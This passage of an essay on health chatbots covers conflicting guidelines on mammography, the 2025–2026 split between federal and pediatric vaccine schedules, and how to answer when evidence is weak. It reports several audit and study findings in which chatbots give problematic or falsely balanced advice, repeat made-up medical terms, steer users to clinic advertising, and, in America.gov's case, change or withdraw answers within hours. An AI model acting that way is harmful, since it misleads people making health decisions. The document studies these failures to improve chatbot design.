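The way a panel reaches agreement can also affect its advice. Yao and colleagues found that expert consensus more often led to unjustified strong recommendations. Among such recommendations from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, 79% of the consensus-based ones favoured the intervention, compared with half of the evidence-based ones. Panels that rely on expert consensus may therefore lean towards recommending intervention.

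### Evidence or values?

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the panels would still give different advice if they agreed on every number. ACP is close to a real example. It used the systematic reviews behind the USPSTF recommendation, along with Canadian and European reviews, and still kept 50 as the age to start. For women aged 40 to 49, it advises a discussion with a doctor because the harms "may outweigh the uncertain benefits."

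Part of the disagreement is about evidence, since ACP calls the benefits uncertain where USPSTF was moderately certain of them. The rest is about values. Better studies could settle whether screening women in their forties prevents 0.3 or 1.3 deaths per 1,000, but not whether either benefit is worth several hundred false alarms to the woman of 42.

It is usually difficult to tell which kind of disagreement is involved. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared seven reference recommendations about chest scans for COVID-19 with 44 recommendations from other guidelines that addressed the same questions. Only 8 of the 44 matched the reference recommendations in both direction and strength. Another 28 matched in direction but not strength, and 8 differed in direction. The researchers tried to explain the differences but couldn't, because the reference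 recommendations didn't report the reasoning they needed.

Only one of the 44 recommendations stated its strength explicitly, so some of those 28 mismatches may come from missing labels. Panels also wrote these guidelines during a pandemic, and older fields may have fewer mismatches. Still, differences in strength were much more common than differences in direction, so a chatbot that checks only whether two bodies say yes or no will miss most disagreements of this kind.

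### Judging how a panel worked

AGREE II is a widely used checklist for the quality of a guideline. The name stands for Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation. It has 23 items in six domains: scope and purpose, stakeholder involvement, rigour of development, clarity of presentation, applicability, and editorial independence. At least two appraisers mark each item from 1 to 7. They then convert the total for each domain into a percentage:

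(marks given − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

Editorial independence has two items, one on the funder's influence and one on the panel members' competing interests. With two appraisers, the lowest possible total is 4 and the highest is 28. If their marks total 20, the score is (20 − 4) ÷ (28 − 4), or 67%.

The 22 COVID-19 guidelines had a median score of 63% for clarity of presentation and 0% for editorial independence. A score of 0% means that the appraisers gave both editorial independence items the lowest mark, as they do when a guideline contains no information about funding or interests. Judging these guidelines by their clarity would therefore give a model no information about who might have influenced them.

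AGREE II rates how a guideline was developed and reported. A panel can do well on both and still weigh harms differently from the person asking. The checklist has no passing score, and its developers advise against combining its six domain scores into one.

The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards are more specific about conflicts of interest. Members with conflicts should be a minority of the panel, and the chair should have none. This will matter for the USPSTF's next breast recommendation. In September 2026, Stein reported in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members* that the new members include specialists instead of experts in prevention and general medicine. AcademyHealth worries that specialists focus on how best to find disease, while the task force is meant to judge whether a service does healthy people more good than harm.

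Reports differ on how many members of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) have waivers for conflicts of interest. The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts* (2026) counted four among the new appointees. AcademyHealth, citing documents that the news site STAT obtained, later reported that all sixteen members of the task force have waivers. The task force's B grade for mammograms from age 40 predates these appointments, so the waivers are no reason to doubt it.

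### A procedure for conflicting guidelines

A chatbot that finds more than one recommendation could work through five steps.

1. Check that the guidelines answer the same question. Advice for women with a BRCA mutation doesn't apply to the woman of 42, and neither do the UK's figures for women over 50. If she had found a lump, no screening advice would apply.
2. Check the date and status of each one. The American Cancer Society's guideline is eleven years old, and the Canadian recommendation is a draft from a task force that no longer exists.
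3. Match the place where the person lives, which may mean the province rather than the country. In Manitoba, women of 40 and over become eligible for screening on 31 December 2026, whatever the national draft advised.
4. Compare how the panels worked. ACP does this for a living clinician's benefit: for *Screening for Breast Cancer in Average-Risk Women* (2019) it appraised national guidelines from around the world together with the evidence they included, and *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026) used only high-quality ones. A chatbot can't run a full AGREE II appraisal in the middle of a conversation, but the owner of a guideline store could add published scores to each record.
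5. Name the source of the disagreement and say what would tip the choice.

If the woman lives in Ohio, the result might be:

> "The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40, which would mean starting now. The American College of Physicians looked at much of the same research and suggests talking it over with a doctor first, because it is less sure of the benefit in your forties and more worried about the harms. Starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents about 1 more death from breast cancer per 1,000 women over their lifetimes. More than a third of women screened through their forties have a false alarm, and a few get treatment for a cancer that would never have hurt them. Starting now makes sense if you could handle a false alarm without much distress, but you might reasonably wait if it would worry you for months. Family history could also change the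 advice, so has anyone in your family had breast or ovarian cancer?"

If she lives in Manchester, the chatbot should begin by saying that the NHS won't invite her until she is 50. It can then explain that American guideline bodies recommend starting earlier, in case she is thinking of paying for a mammogram herself. If she lives in Winnipeg, it should begin with the new eligibility date.

### American advice for patients elsewhere

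Models often get the third step wrong. In the Google study built on BMJ Best Practice, Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 patient cases on points where the American and international editions differ. Each case had an American and an international version, each with its own marking criteria, and the prompt included the patient's region.

Without outside sources, the seven Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions than on the international ones. Web search raised adherence by 4.2 points on the international versions and lowered it by 0.4 points on the American ones. Supplying the matching edition raised international adherence by 18.9 points and reduced the gap to 5.4 points.

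Even with the right edition, the models averaged 82.4% on American versions and 77.0% on international ones. Their scores without it work out to about 69% and 58%, so they missed the local recommendation in roughly four out of ten international cases.

Some of these mistakes would be hard for a patient to spot. The models might mention NHS pathways or a transfer by 999, the British emergency number, while still applying American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. Similarly, a chatbot could tell a 42-year-old woman in Manchester to "ask your GP about your routine NHS mammogram", and she would have no reason to suspect that the advice came from another country.

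The gap may be wider for people in poorer countries, because both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy health systems. The researchers hadn't checked the automated grader against physicians on the regional cases.

Models' accuracy in naming guidelines also varies by region. Tan and colleagues found that no model named the right guideline more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international organisation. GPT-5 did better than the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen on guidelines from most places, but not on those from mainland China. Four of the eight models never named the right guideline from ESNM, a small European society for gut disorders.

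Both tests marked each answer against one recommendation, so neither measured whether a model notices that two bodies disagree and explains why. A model could get full marks in the regional test by following the local edition and never mentioning that doctors elsewhere do something else.

### Four simpler rules

A developer might prefer something shorter than five steps.

"Follow the local body" is the best of the short rules, because the local body usually knows which tests are available and who pays for them. It gives the woman in Ohio a clear answer, although it leaves out ACP's doubts. In Winnipeg it is unclear which body counts as local, and the province and the national draft give different advice. In Manchester the rule would turn "the NHS doesn't invite women of 42" into the different claim "you don't need a mammogram". The rule also depends on the local body's advice being sound,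 and American medical societies no longer accept that federal advice on childhood vaccines is.

A rule to follow the best-made guideline wouldn't settle this case. USPSTF and the Canadian task force both commissioned systematic reviews and explained their grades, so carelessness by either one is unlikely to explain why their advice differs. The rule would work better for the COVID-19 guidelines, many of which had obvious gaps.

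A chatbot told to present all sides would give the woman a list of ages and intervals from half a dozen bodies, which she could have found herself. The list would give an expired guideline the same weight as a current one and, if the model relied on its memory, would probably favour large American organisations. Despite the detail, the answer would still be equivocal unless it explained why the bodies disagree and which advice applies to her.

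The last rule, taking the most cautious advice, fails because both sides can call their advice cautious. A radiologist would say that caution means a mammogram every year from 40, while someone more worried about overdiagnosis would say it means leaving healthy women alone until 50. The rule makes sense for some drug interactions, where avoiding the combination has little downside, but screening and not screening can both cause harm.

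### A draft rule

This rule is an illustration.

> When guideline bodies disagree, first check that they are answering this person's question. Lead with the current advice of the body that covers where the person lives, and state it as firmly as that body does. If a well-made guideline from elsewhere differs in a way that could change the person's decision, briefly mention it and explain whether the disagreement is about the evidence, how to weigh benefits against harms, or cost. Then say what would favor one choice over the other. Tell the person if the local advice is old or only a draft. If you don't know where they live and the answer depends on it, ask.

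An answer fails if it says only that "guidelines vary" or lists every guideline body without saying which applies. It also fails, less obviously, if it tells the woman that "experts aren't sure" when their disagreement is mostly about how much a false alarm matters, because she may then wait for research that can't answer her question.

Testers can ask the chatbot her question three times, changing only where she lives, from Ohio to Manchester to Winnipeg. The opening advice should change each time, but the estimates of benefit and harm should stay the same unless the chatbot explains why it used different ones.

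## When an official health body and medical societies part ways

Leading with the local health body's advice makes sense if that body reviewed the evidence properly. In the United States, the main medical societies no longer believe that federal advice on childhood vaccines rests on a proper review of the evidence. A chatbot answering a parent's question about vaccines therefore has to choose whose recommendation to put first.

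### How the vaccine schedule split

For decades, American parents had one childhood vaccine schedule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, took advice from outside experts on its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents about 67,000 pediatricians and pediatric specialists, worked with the agency so that both issued the same recommendations.

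In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed nearly all the members of ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and chose new ones. For more than 30 years the CDC had advised giving every newborn a hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours of birth. In December 2025 the new panel voted to drop that advice for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

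In January 2026 the CDC went further and cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases for which it recommended vaccinating every child. The 11 are measles, mumps, rubella, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, chickenpox, human papillomavirus, pneumococcal disease and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b. It recommended some other vaccines, such as hepatitis A, only for children at high risk. For influenza, COVID-19 and several others, it advised shared decision-making between parents and a clinician.

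Later that month the academy published its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases, as reported in CBS News' *American Academy of Pediatrics releases childhood vaccine recommendations that differ from CDC*. Twelve medical organisations, including the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Family Physicians, endorsed it, according to Gounder's *Who Sets the Vaccine Schedule Now?*

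The academy and other groups had already sued the government over earlier vaccine decisions, and added the January change to the case. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, suspended the new schedule while the case continues. He also froze the appointments of 13 of ACIP's 15 new members, according to History of Vaccines, and suspended the panel's votes. Murphy wrote that changing the schedule without consulting ACIP suggested "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee" (quoted in YubaNet). He ruled on how the government had made its decisions, not on their scientific merit.

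The government appealed. In June its lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". On 10 August President Trump reissued the recommendations himself in the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). His order lists the same 11 diseases and also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once they are available in the United States, although the manufacturer Merck has said this could take up to ten years.

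The American Public Health Association, one of the plaintiffs, describes the case as ongoing, so the court's suspension appears to remain in force in December 2026. The federal government therefore has a suspended schedule, an older schedule that the court restored, and a presidential order that repeats much of the suspended schedule, while the academy still recommends its 18.

States decide which vaccines children need for school. The August order advises them to reconsider their requirements and directs the Attorney General to support legal challenges to some state laws. The Washington State Department of Health still recommends the newborn dose of hepatitis B vaccine.

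Insurance coverage has changed less. An earlier order, issued in May, called for insurers to keep covering vaccines in every category without charging families. Gounder reports that major insurers have promised to cover everything the CDC recommended in late 2025, but only through 2026. After that, a chatbot should check whether the promise still holds before repeating it.

### The reasons each side gives

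The government bases its argument mainly on what other countries do. The May order, *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (Trump, 2026), cites a federal assessment that found the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any peer nation, and more than twice as many doses as some European ones. Most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through education and public trust, without mandates. The August order adds parental choice and informed consent.

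The academy replies that its schedule reflects the disease risks and the health care system of the United States. Sean O'Leary, who chairs its infectious diseases committee, said there was "no medically justified reason" to downgrade the recommendations. Anders Hviid of Denmark's Statens Serum Institut raised a similar objection to copying another country's schedule. He called public health "population-specific" and said that Denmark and the United States are very different countries, according to Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr Panel Picks*.

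In GRADE terms, moving a vaccine from "all children" to shared decision-making is roughly a change from a strong recommendation to a conditional one. A panel could justify this by showing that the benefit is smaller or less certain than it had thought, that the harm is greater, or that informed parents differ widely in what they want. Neither order gives an estimate of effect or a certainty rating for any vaccine. The May order says the federal assessment looked at clinical evidence, but it reports only the assessment's conclusions about other countries.

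If competent panels in several rich countries looked at similar research and recommended fewer vaccines, the American advice may depend partly on values or cost, as the advice on mammograms does. That is a good reason to review the schedule, but comparing countries' schedules doesn't help a parent work out how much protection a child loses by skipping the rotavirus vaccine.

The academy kept the old schedule almost unchanged, so its advice draws on years of ACIP's earlier reviews. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes those reviews. The panel worked on a new vaccine every month for one to two years before regulators licensed it. Dozens of people reviewed data from manufacturers, health departments, insurers and universities, and professional societies took part. By contrast, the president based the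 August list on consultation with his advisers and a "review of available scientific evidence".

The older process is much better documented, but that doesn't prove every recommendation it produced should be strong. A careful panel might well make one or two of the disputed ones conditional. To persuade people of that, the government would have to publish its ratings for each vaccine and outcome.

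At the signing, Trump said the order concerned autism "in particular". The order itself doesn't mention autism, and the best available evidence shows the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't cause it. A chatbot explaining the government's case should give the published reasons and correct the claim about autism if the parent raises it.

A similar dispute could arise over the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose new members have already drawn criticism. The grades that chatbots quote today predate those appointments. Before adding a final grade issued by the new members, the owner of a guideline store should check that they commissioned a systematic review and used the published grade definitions.

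### What the government's own chatbot does

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 such sources and that Google is a technology partner. America.gov is close to a real-world test of the rule that a chatbot should defer to official bodies.

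Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), published the day after the launch, she reported that it got some things right and some wrong. She also noted that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

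One physician's judgment of 37 answers can't establish an error rate, and America.gov's responses were changing within hours. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) describes asking it whether grocery prices had fallen. It answered in the morning, refused in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it also stopped discussing past elections.

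Legum also asked America.gov about the president's claim that the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. It replied that the country had no such requirement and that CDC materials described protection against 14 diseases before the age of two. The August order recommends vaccinating all children against only 11 diseases at any age, so the figure of 14 probably comes from an older page.

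In that case the older material led to an answer that contradicted the president. But a chatbot restricted to official sources is only as independent as those sources, and if an agency rewrites its pages, the chatbot's answers will change too. Until the old pages are replaced, the store can contain both old and new ones, and the answer to a parent may depend on which one the search finds.

### Tests of commercial chatbots

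There is little evidence on how commercial chatbots handle this dispute. In October, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) described an informal set of questions that a University of Pennsylvania center put to ChatGPT. ChatGPT responded that vaccination was strongly recommended and that two doses are 97% effective. When asked what to tell a doctor to support refusing the vaccine, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern.

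ChatGPT did less well when the testers asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks. It promised to separate papers on real side effects from those that later work had contradicted, but then listed none. A worried parent could easily take that as evasion.

Both the government and the academy recommend measles vaccination for every child, so these questions couldn't show which side ChatGPT follows when they differ. PJ Media's opinion piece *ChatGPT vs Newborn Hepatitis B Vaccine Skeptics* (2026) offers more relevant evidence. When asked why a baby whose mother tests negative shouldn't skip the vaccine, ChatGPT defended the newborn dose, although the CDC no longer recommended it for all such babies. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that ChatGPT wasn't simply repeating the current federal position. A useful test would ask several chatbots the same questions about hepatitis B, rotavirus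 and influenza.

### Should a chatbot defer to the official body?

The best argument for deferring to the government is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule an agency, as Murphy did, but nobody elected the people who write a chatbot's rules. The Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?* cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If OpenAI decided the CDC was no longer trustworthy, that decision could have as large an effect as a national policy without going through any public process.

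This argument is convincing for questions of policy, because an elected government is entitled to decide what to pay for and, within the law, what to require. But winning an election gives it no special knowledge of how often infected babies develop lifelong disease, and a parent who asks whether a vaccine is worthwhile is mostly asking about such facts.

Deference also fails to provide a stable answer. The table shows the federal advice for a newborn whose mother tested negative for hepatitis B.

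| From | Federal advice |
|---|---|
| 1991 | First dose within 24 hours of birth |
| December 2025 | Parents and clinician decide whether and when to start |
| March 2026 | Older advice returns after the court suspends the panel's votes |
| August 2026 | Presidential order lists the vaccine for high-risk groups and for shared decision-making, although the suspension continues |

A chatbot that followed each announcement would have reversed its advice twice by March and might have reversed it again in August. Washington's health department tells clinicians that the evidence for the newborn dose has not changed.

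### Should it defer to the medical societies?

The societies' members treat the children who catch these diseases, and the advice they endorse is backed by years of published review. A parent is also likely to hear the same advice at the next appointment, since many pediatricians follow the academy. A developer could adopt this rule without making its own judgment about vaccines.

But the developer would still have to choose which societies count. The twelve endorsements are also weaker evidence than they look, because the organisations endorsed one schedule and did not carry out twelve separate reviews. Professional bodies also make mistakes, such as the many unjustified strong recommendations in American heart guidelines. A rule of always siding with the societies would preserve such errors even when a government panel had done better work.

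### Should it report both?

Explaining both positions to parents, and how each side reached its own, keeps the chatbot from deferring blindly to either. It also prepares parents for advice they will probably hear elsewhere. If a chatbot leaves out the federal position and a mother then hears it from the president on television, she may conclude that the chatbot was hiding something and stop believing everything else it told her.

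The danger is false balance, or presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. "The CDC and pediatricians disagree, so talk to your doctor" is accurate, but it turns a dispute between institutions into doubt about the vaccine. The Center for Global Development warns that an ambiguous signal confuses people and raises more questions, which clinicians have little time to answer. AzPHA, Arizona's public health association, says that routine recommendations make vaccination normal and that shared decision-making weakens this effect even when insurance still covers the vaccine.

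Reporting both positions is still the best of the three rules, provided the chatbot leads with the better-supported advice. This makes the developer a judge to some extent, but it can limit itself to judging what outsiders can check, such as whether a body reviewed the evidence systematically, published its ratings, disclosed its members' interests and followed its own procedures. Anthropic already asks Claude to put evidence ahead of official positions, and it could use these questions to make that principle depend less on Claude's own impressions.

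The same questions have to apply to both sides. If a future CDC published a careful review showing that one vaccine did little good, and the academy answered only that it had always recommended that vaccine, the chatbot should lead with the CDC's conclusion.

### Does a newborn need the hepatitis B vaccine?

If a pregnant woman in Ohio asks a chatbot this question, the answer depends first on her test result. The federal change applied only to babies whose mothers test negative, and it kept the advice to vaccinate at birth if the mother has the virus.

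Even the change is easy to misreport. CBS News describes the December vote as a recommendation to delay the first dose until two months of age. HHS's *Hepatitis B Immunization* describes an individual decision about "when or if" to start. A chatbot that relied on only one of these could tell the woman either that the government advises waiting or that it leaves the choice to her.

According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, a baby infected with hepatitis B in the first year has a 90% chance of lifelong infection, and 25% of people with lifelong infection die of it. Multiplying the two gives about 22 deaths for every 100 infected babies. A chatbot that presented this as the risk of skipping the vaccine would frighten parents unfairly, because it applies only to babies who have caught the virus.

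According to WGCU's *Trump advises parents on hepatitis B vaccine* (2025), before routine newborn vaccination began in 1991, about 18,000 American children a year caught the virus before the age of ten, about half of them from someone other than their mother. With some 4 million births a year, those 9,000 infections mean that a child's chance of catching it this way was roughly 2 in 1,000. The chance is probably lower for an unvaccinated child today, because vaccination has left fewer people to catch the virus from. A two-month delay also covers only a small part of those ten years.

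For a baby whose mother tested negative, the newborn dose protects against a small chance of a very serious disease. There are also practical reasons to give it, since tests and records are occasionally wrong, and Washington's health department warns that children who start late are less likely to finish the series. The known harms are minor. Given all this, most parents would probably accept the dose, although a panel could reasonably ask whether nearly all of them would.

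A good answer might be:

> "Yes, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends the first dose within 24 hours of birth. If you have hepatitis B or haven't been tested, it's urgent. If you tested negative, your baby's risk is small, but babies can catch the virus from other people. About 9 in 10 babies infected in their first year have it for life. The vaccine has a long safety record. You may hear that this is now up to parents. In December 2025, a federal panel voted to leave the choice to parents when the mother tests negative, and a presidential order in August was similar. A court has suspended the panel's vote because the government probably broke the rules when it chose the members. The government argues that other wealthy countries recommend fewer vaccines, but it still calls this one safe and effective for babies at risk. Have you been tested, and does anyone in your home have hepatitis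 B?"

The answer gives the federal position and its main reason without suggesting that new evidence has cast doubt on the vaccine. For a woman in Nairobi, the chatbot should give the Kenyan advice and mention the American dispute only if she asks.

To give this answer, the chatbot needs a record that a court has suspended the vote. Guideline records should therefore include a legal status field that someone updates whenever a court rules.

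### A draft rule

This rule is an illustration.

When an official health body and the main medical societies disagree, a health chatbot should compare how each reached its advice: whether it reviewed the evidence systematically, published its ratings and reasons, disclosed conflicts of interest and followed its own procedures. The chatbot should lead with the better-supported advice, whoever issued it, then briefly say what the other side advises, why, and whether that advice is in force. It shouldn't describe the evidence as uncertain merely because institutions disagree. For questions about law, insurance or school requirements, it should use current official sources.

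An answer about a well-supported vaccine would show false balance if it opened with "experts disagree." It would fail in the opposite direction if it never mentioned the federal position or speculated about officials' motives. Testers should also look for answers that change after a political announcement even though the evidence is the same. To check whether a model has learned to favor one side, they can give it invented documents in which the government reviewed the evidence carefully and the societies did not, and see whether its opening advice changes.

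## When the evidence is weak or missing

Decades of research can inform an answer to a parent's question about the hepatitis B vaccine, but many other health questions haven't been studied, or the studies are too small or badly run to settle them. In *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, McNeil (2026) gives examples such as whether magnesium helps with sleep and whether to take a probiotic after antibiotics. He argues that AI almost never answers such questions with "we don't know". McNeil founded the fact-checking site Metafact, so he has a stake in the problem, but GPT-5's poor results on Cochrane questions with too little evidence are consistent with his claim.

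### Four meanings of "no evidence"

"There's no evidence that it works" can be an accurate sentence in four different situations.

| State of the research | Example | What a chatbot could say |
|---|---|---|
| No studies exist | A herbal tea taken with a cancer drug that regulators approved last month | "Nobody has studied whether this tea is safe with your drug." |
| Studies are too few or too poor | A doctor checking the skin of people without symptoms for cancer | "Researchers have looked at this, but not well enough to tell whether it saves lives." |
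| Good studies show no effect | Ginkgo to prevent dementia | "A large trial found that ginkgo doesn't prevent dementia." |
| Good studies show harm | Beta carotene supplements for smokers | "Don't take beta carotene if you smoke. In large trials it led to more lung cancers." |

Someone taking ginkgo for their memory could save the money, and a smoker taking beta carotene should stop today. Neither could learn that from the phrase "no evidence", and someone asking about a skin check might wrongly conclude from it that the check doesn't work. "No evidence of harm" is just as ambiguous and more dangerous, because it sounds reassuring even when nobody has looked for harm.

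A chatbot needs good grounds for saying that no studies exist. If it has only run a web search, it should say that it didn't find any. Guideline panels search more thoroughly, but even they can leave it unclear whether there are no studies or only bad ones. The North American Spine Society's 2024 guidelines on vertebral compression fractures, in which a bone of the spine collapses, cover 51 questions. For 17 of them, the answer is that the review found "no studies to adequately address this question", which could mean either.

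Claims of "no effect" also need care. In the main ginkgo trial, which followed about 3,000 older people, the confidence interval ran from a 6% lower rate of dementia with ginkgo to a 33% higher rate, which rules out a large benefit. A trial of 40 people that found no difference would rule out very little, so it belongs in the second row of the table.

### An audit of five chatbots

Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues tested five chatbots on subjects where misinformation is common (*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, *BMJ Open*, 2026). In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, with ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. These were the free versions available at the time, according to Eickhoff's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound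 convincing* (2026), so they are now almost two years old.

Two experts in each field rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*.

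Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Grok had the largest share of problematic answers at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%. (BMJ Group describes the 58% as highly problematic answers alone, but that figure fits the audit's other figures only if it covers both categories.) The overall differences between chatbots could be due to chance, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict.

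The field mattered more. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of the answers were still problematic, and worst on nutrition. Tiller told a reporter that the experts had rated 72% of the nutrition answers as ineffective or harmful if followed, according to the Oman Observer's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?*

Open questions also produced many more highly problematic answers than closed ones (40 versus 9), although each type made up half the questions. Closed questions usually had one correct answer, while open ones typically called for a list. Eickhoff gives an example of the open questions people ask in real life: "Which supplements are best for overall health?" The question assumes that some supplements improve overall health, and answering with a numbered list implies the same. A better reply would begin by saying that most healthy people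 who eat a varied diet have little to gain from supplements.

Advice to see a professional didn't prevent these failures. *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports how many of each chatbot's 50 answers included a caveat or recommended a medical expert, from 28 for ChatGPT to 44 for Gemini. Across the five chatbots, the total was 179, which leaves 71 answers with neither. Since 124 answers were problematic, at least 53 of them must have included a caveat or recommended an expert.

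The audit probably overstates how often chatbots go wrong in ordinary use, because it used questions designed to push models towards bad advice. Newer models have also done better on other tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' questions about breathing problems were clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. But those questions were easier and covered a better-researched subject, so the two studies can't show how much the models have improved.

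Chatbots may still be weak on supplements. *Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* tested each model ten times on the same questions for women who run marathons. GPT-5.3 Instant mentioned nitrate and beta-alanine in all ten answers about supplements. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned nitrate in five and beta-alanine in seven, so which supplements a runner heard about depended partly on chance.

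Thin evidence may well be part of the reason chatbots fail on nutrition, but nutrition also attracts more advertising than vaccines do, and the questions on the two topics were different. A fairer comparison would use strong and weak evidence from the same guideline.

### Spine fractures: less accurate, slightly more candid

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5*, using the spine society's guidelines. The society grades its recommendations A (recommended), B (suggested), C (may be considered) or I (insufficient evidence to recommend for or against). The researchers turned each of 87 recommendations into a closed question and put the questions to both models in August 2025, with web search off and an instruction to answer as an experienced spine surgeon. Four surgeons scored the answers from 1 to 5, seeing the guideline's recommendation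 but not the model's name.

| Average score (5 is best) | Grades A to C | Grade I |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.51 | 3.80 |
| Avoiding made-up or distorted content | 4.54 | 4.09 |
| Acknowledging limits | 3.82 | 3.99 |

The models were less accurate where the evidence was insufficient, but acknowledged their limits slightly better there. Chen and colleagues see this better acknowledgment as progress in self-restraint. That reading is generous, since the difference is only 0.17 points on a five-point scale and the researchers describe their comparisons by grade as exploratory.

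The two results can both be true because a model can mention that the evidence is limited and then recommend the operation anyway. Chen and colleagues found that some answers turned a statement of insufficient evidence into a definite claim, and others recommended treatment the guideline did not support. Twenty of the closed questions drew a low-scoring answer from at least one model, and 13 of those were grade I. Rules therefore need to cover what a model recommends as well as whether it admits uncertainty, because the main fault is in the recommendation.

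The researchers dropped the 17 hardest questions, those for which the society had found no adequate studies, so the scores don't show how either model responds when there is no adequate evidence to summarize. All four surgeons also worked at the same hospital. The prompt referred to an experienced surgeon, which may have led the models to give firmer answers than a patient would get.

### What fills the gap

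When researchers have published little about a treatment, a model may rely on whatever else people have written about it. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, on common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Private clinics sell stem cell treatments for all three conditions, and the chatbots directed people to potentially misleading information from such clinics. Clinics have an incentive to publish pages about the treatments they sell, and universities with no results have nothing to post, so a web search on a poorly studied treatment can easily return mostly advertising.

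False information can also come from the person asking. Eickhoff describes an American study in which researchers put made-up medical terms in their prompts, and chatbots readily repeated and elaborated on them. An invented disease is an extreme case of a subject with no studies. A model that can write a plausible paragraph about one could do the same for a real treatment that nobody has tested.

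People often ask health chatbots questions that assume a claim they have read somewhere, such as "Since turmeric shrinks tumors, how much should I take?" A model that answers only with a dose implies that the claim is true. It should first check whether anyone has shown that turmeric shrinks tumors in people.

### When standard care turns out to be wrong

Doctors can also be confident about weakly supported treatments. In a medical reversal, better studies show that an established practice doesn't work or does harm.

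In the 1980s doctors commonly gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because irregular beats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the two drugs with a placebo. The drugs reduced irregular beats, a surrogate outcome, but more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

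In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice and 138 supported it. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole. Still, the reversals show that when nobody has properly tested a treatment, its popularity among doctors is poor evidence that it works.

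A chatbot should not infer "this works" from "doctors often prescribe this". If the only support for a treatment is a laboratory value or a plausible mechanism, the chatbot should say so. It also has to be careful with old text, because doctors wrote a great deal in favor of many practices before a trial overturned them, and the model may have learned from all of it.

Weak evidence alone isn't a good reason to dismiss a treatment. Panels sometimes have good reason to make firm recommendations on thin evidence, and 138 of those practices held up. If a chatbot told someone to stop a heart drug because the evidence was weak, stopping could do more harm than taking the drug.

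### Answering when nothing is settled

A man with a rare muscle disease might ask a chatbot about a drug that doctors have tried in twelve published cases and that no guideline covers. The chatbot can still tell him a lot.

The chatbot can tell him that nine of the twelve patients got stronger, and that doctors are more likely to publish successes than failures. It can also say how large the benefit might be, for example that some patients climbed stairs again but none stopped needing a walking aid. If thousands of people take the same drug for arthritis, its side effects are much better known than its benefits for him, and the chatbot should list them along with the price. It should mention any treatment with better evidence, such as an exercise program tested in similar diseases, and any trial he could join. It should also tell him that trouble breathing or swallowing needs urgent care,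 whatever he decides about the drug.

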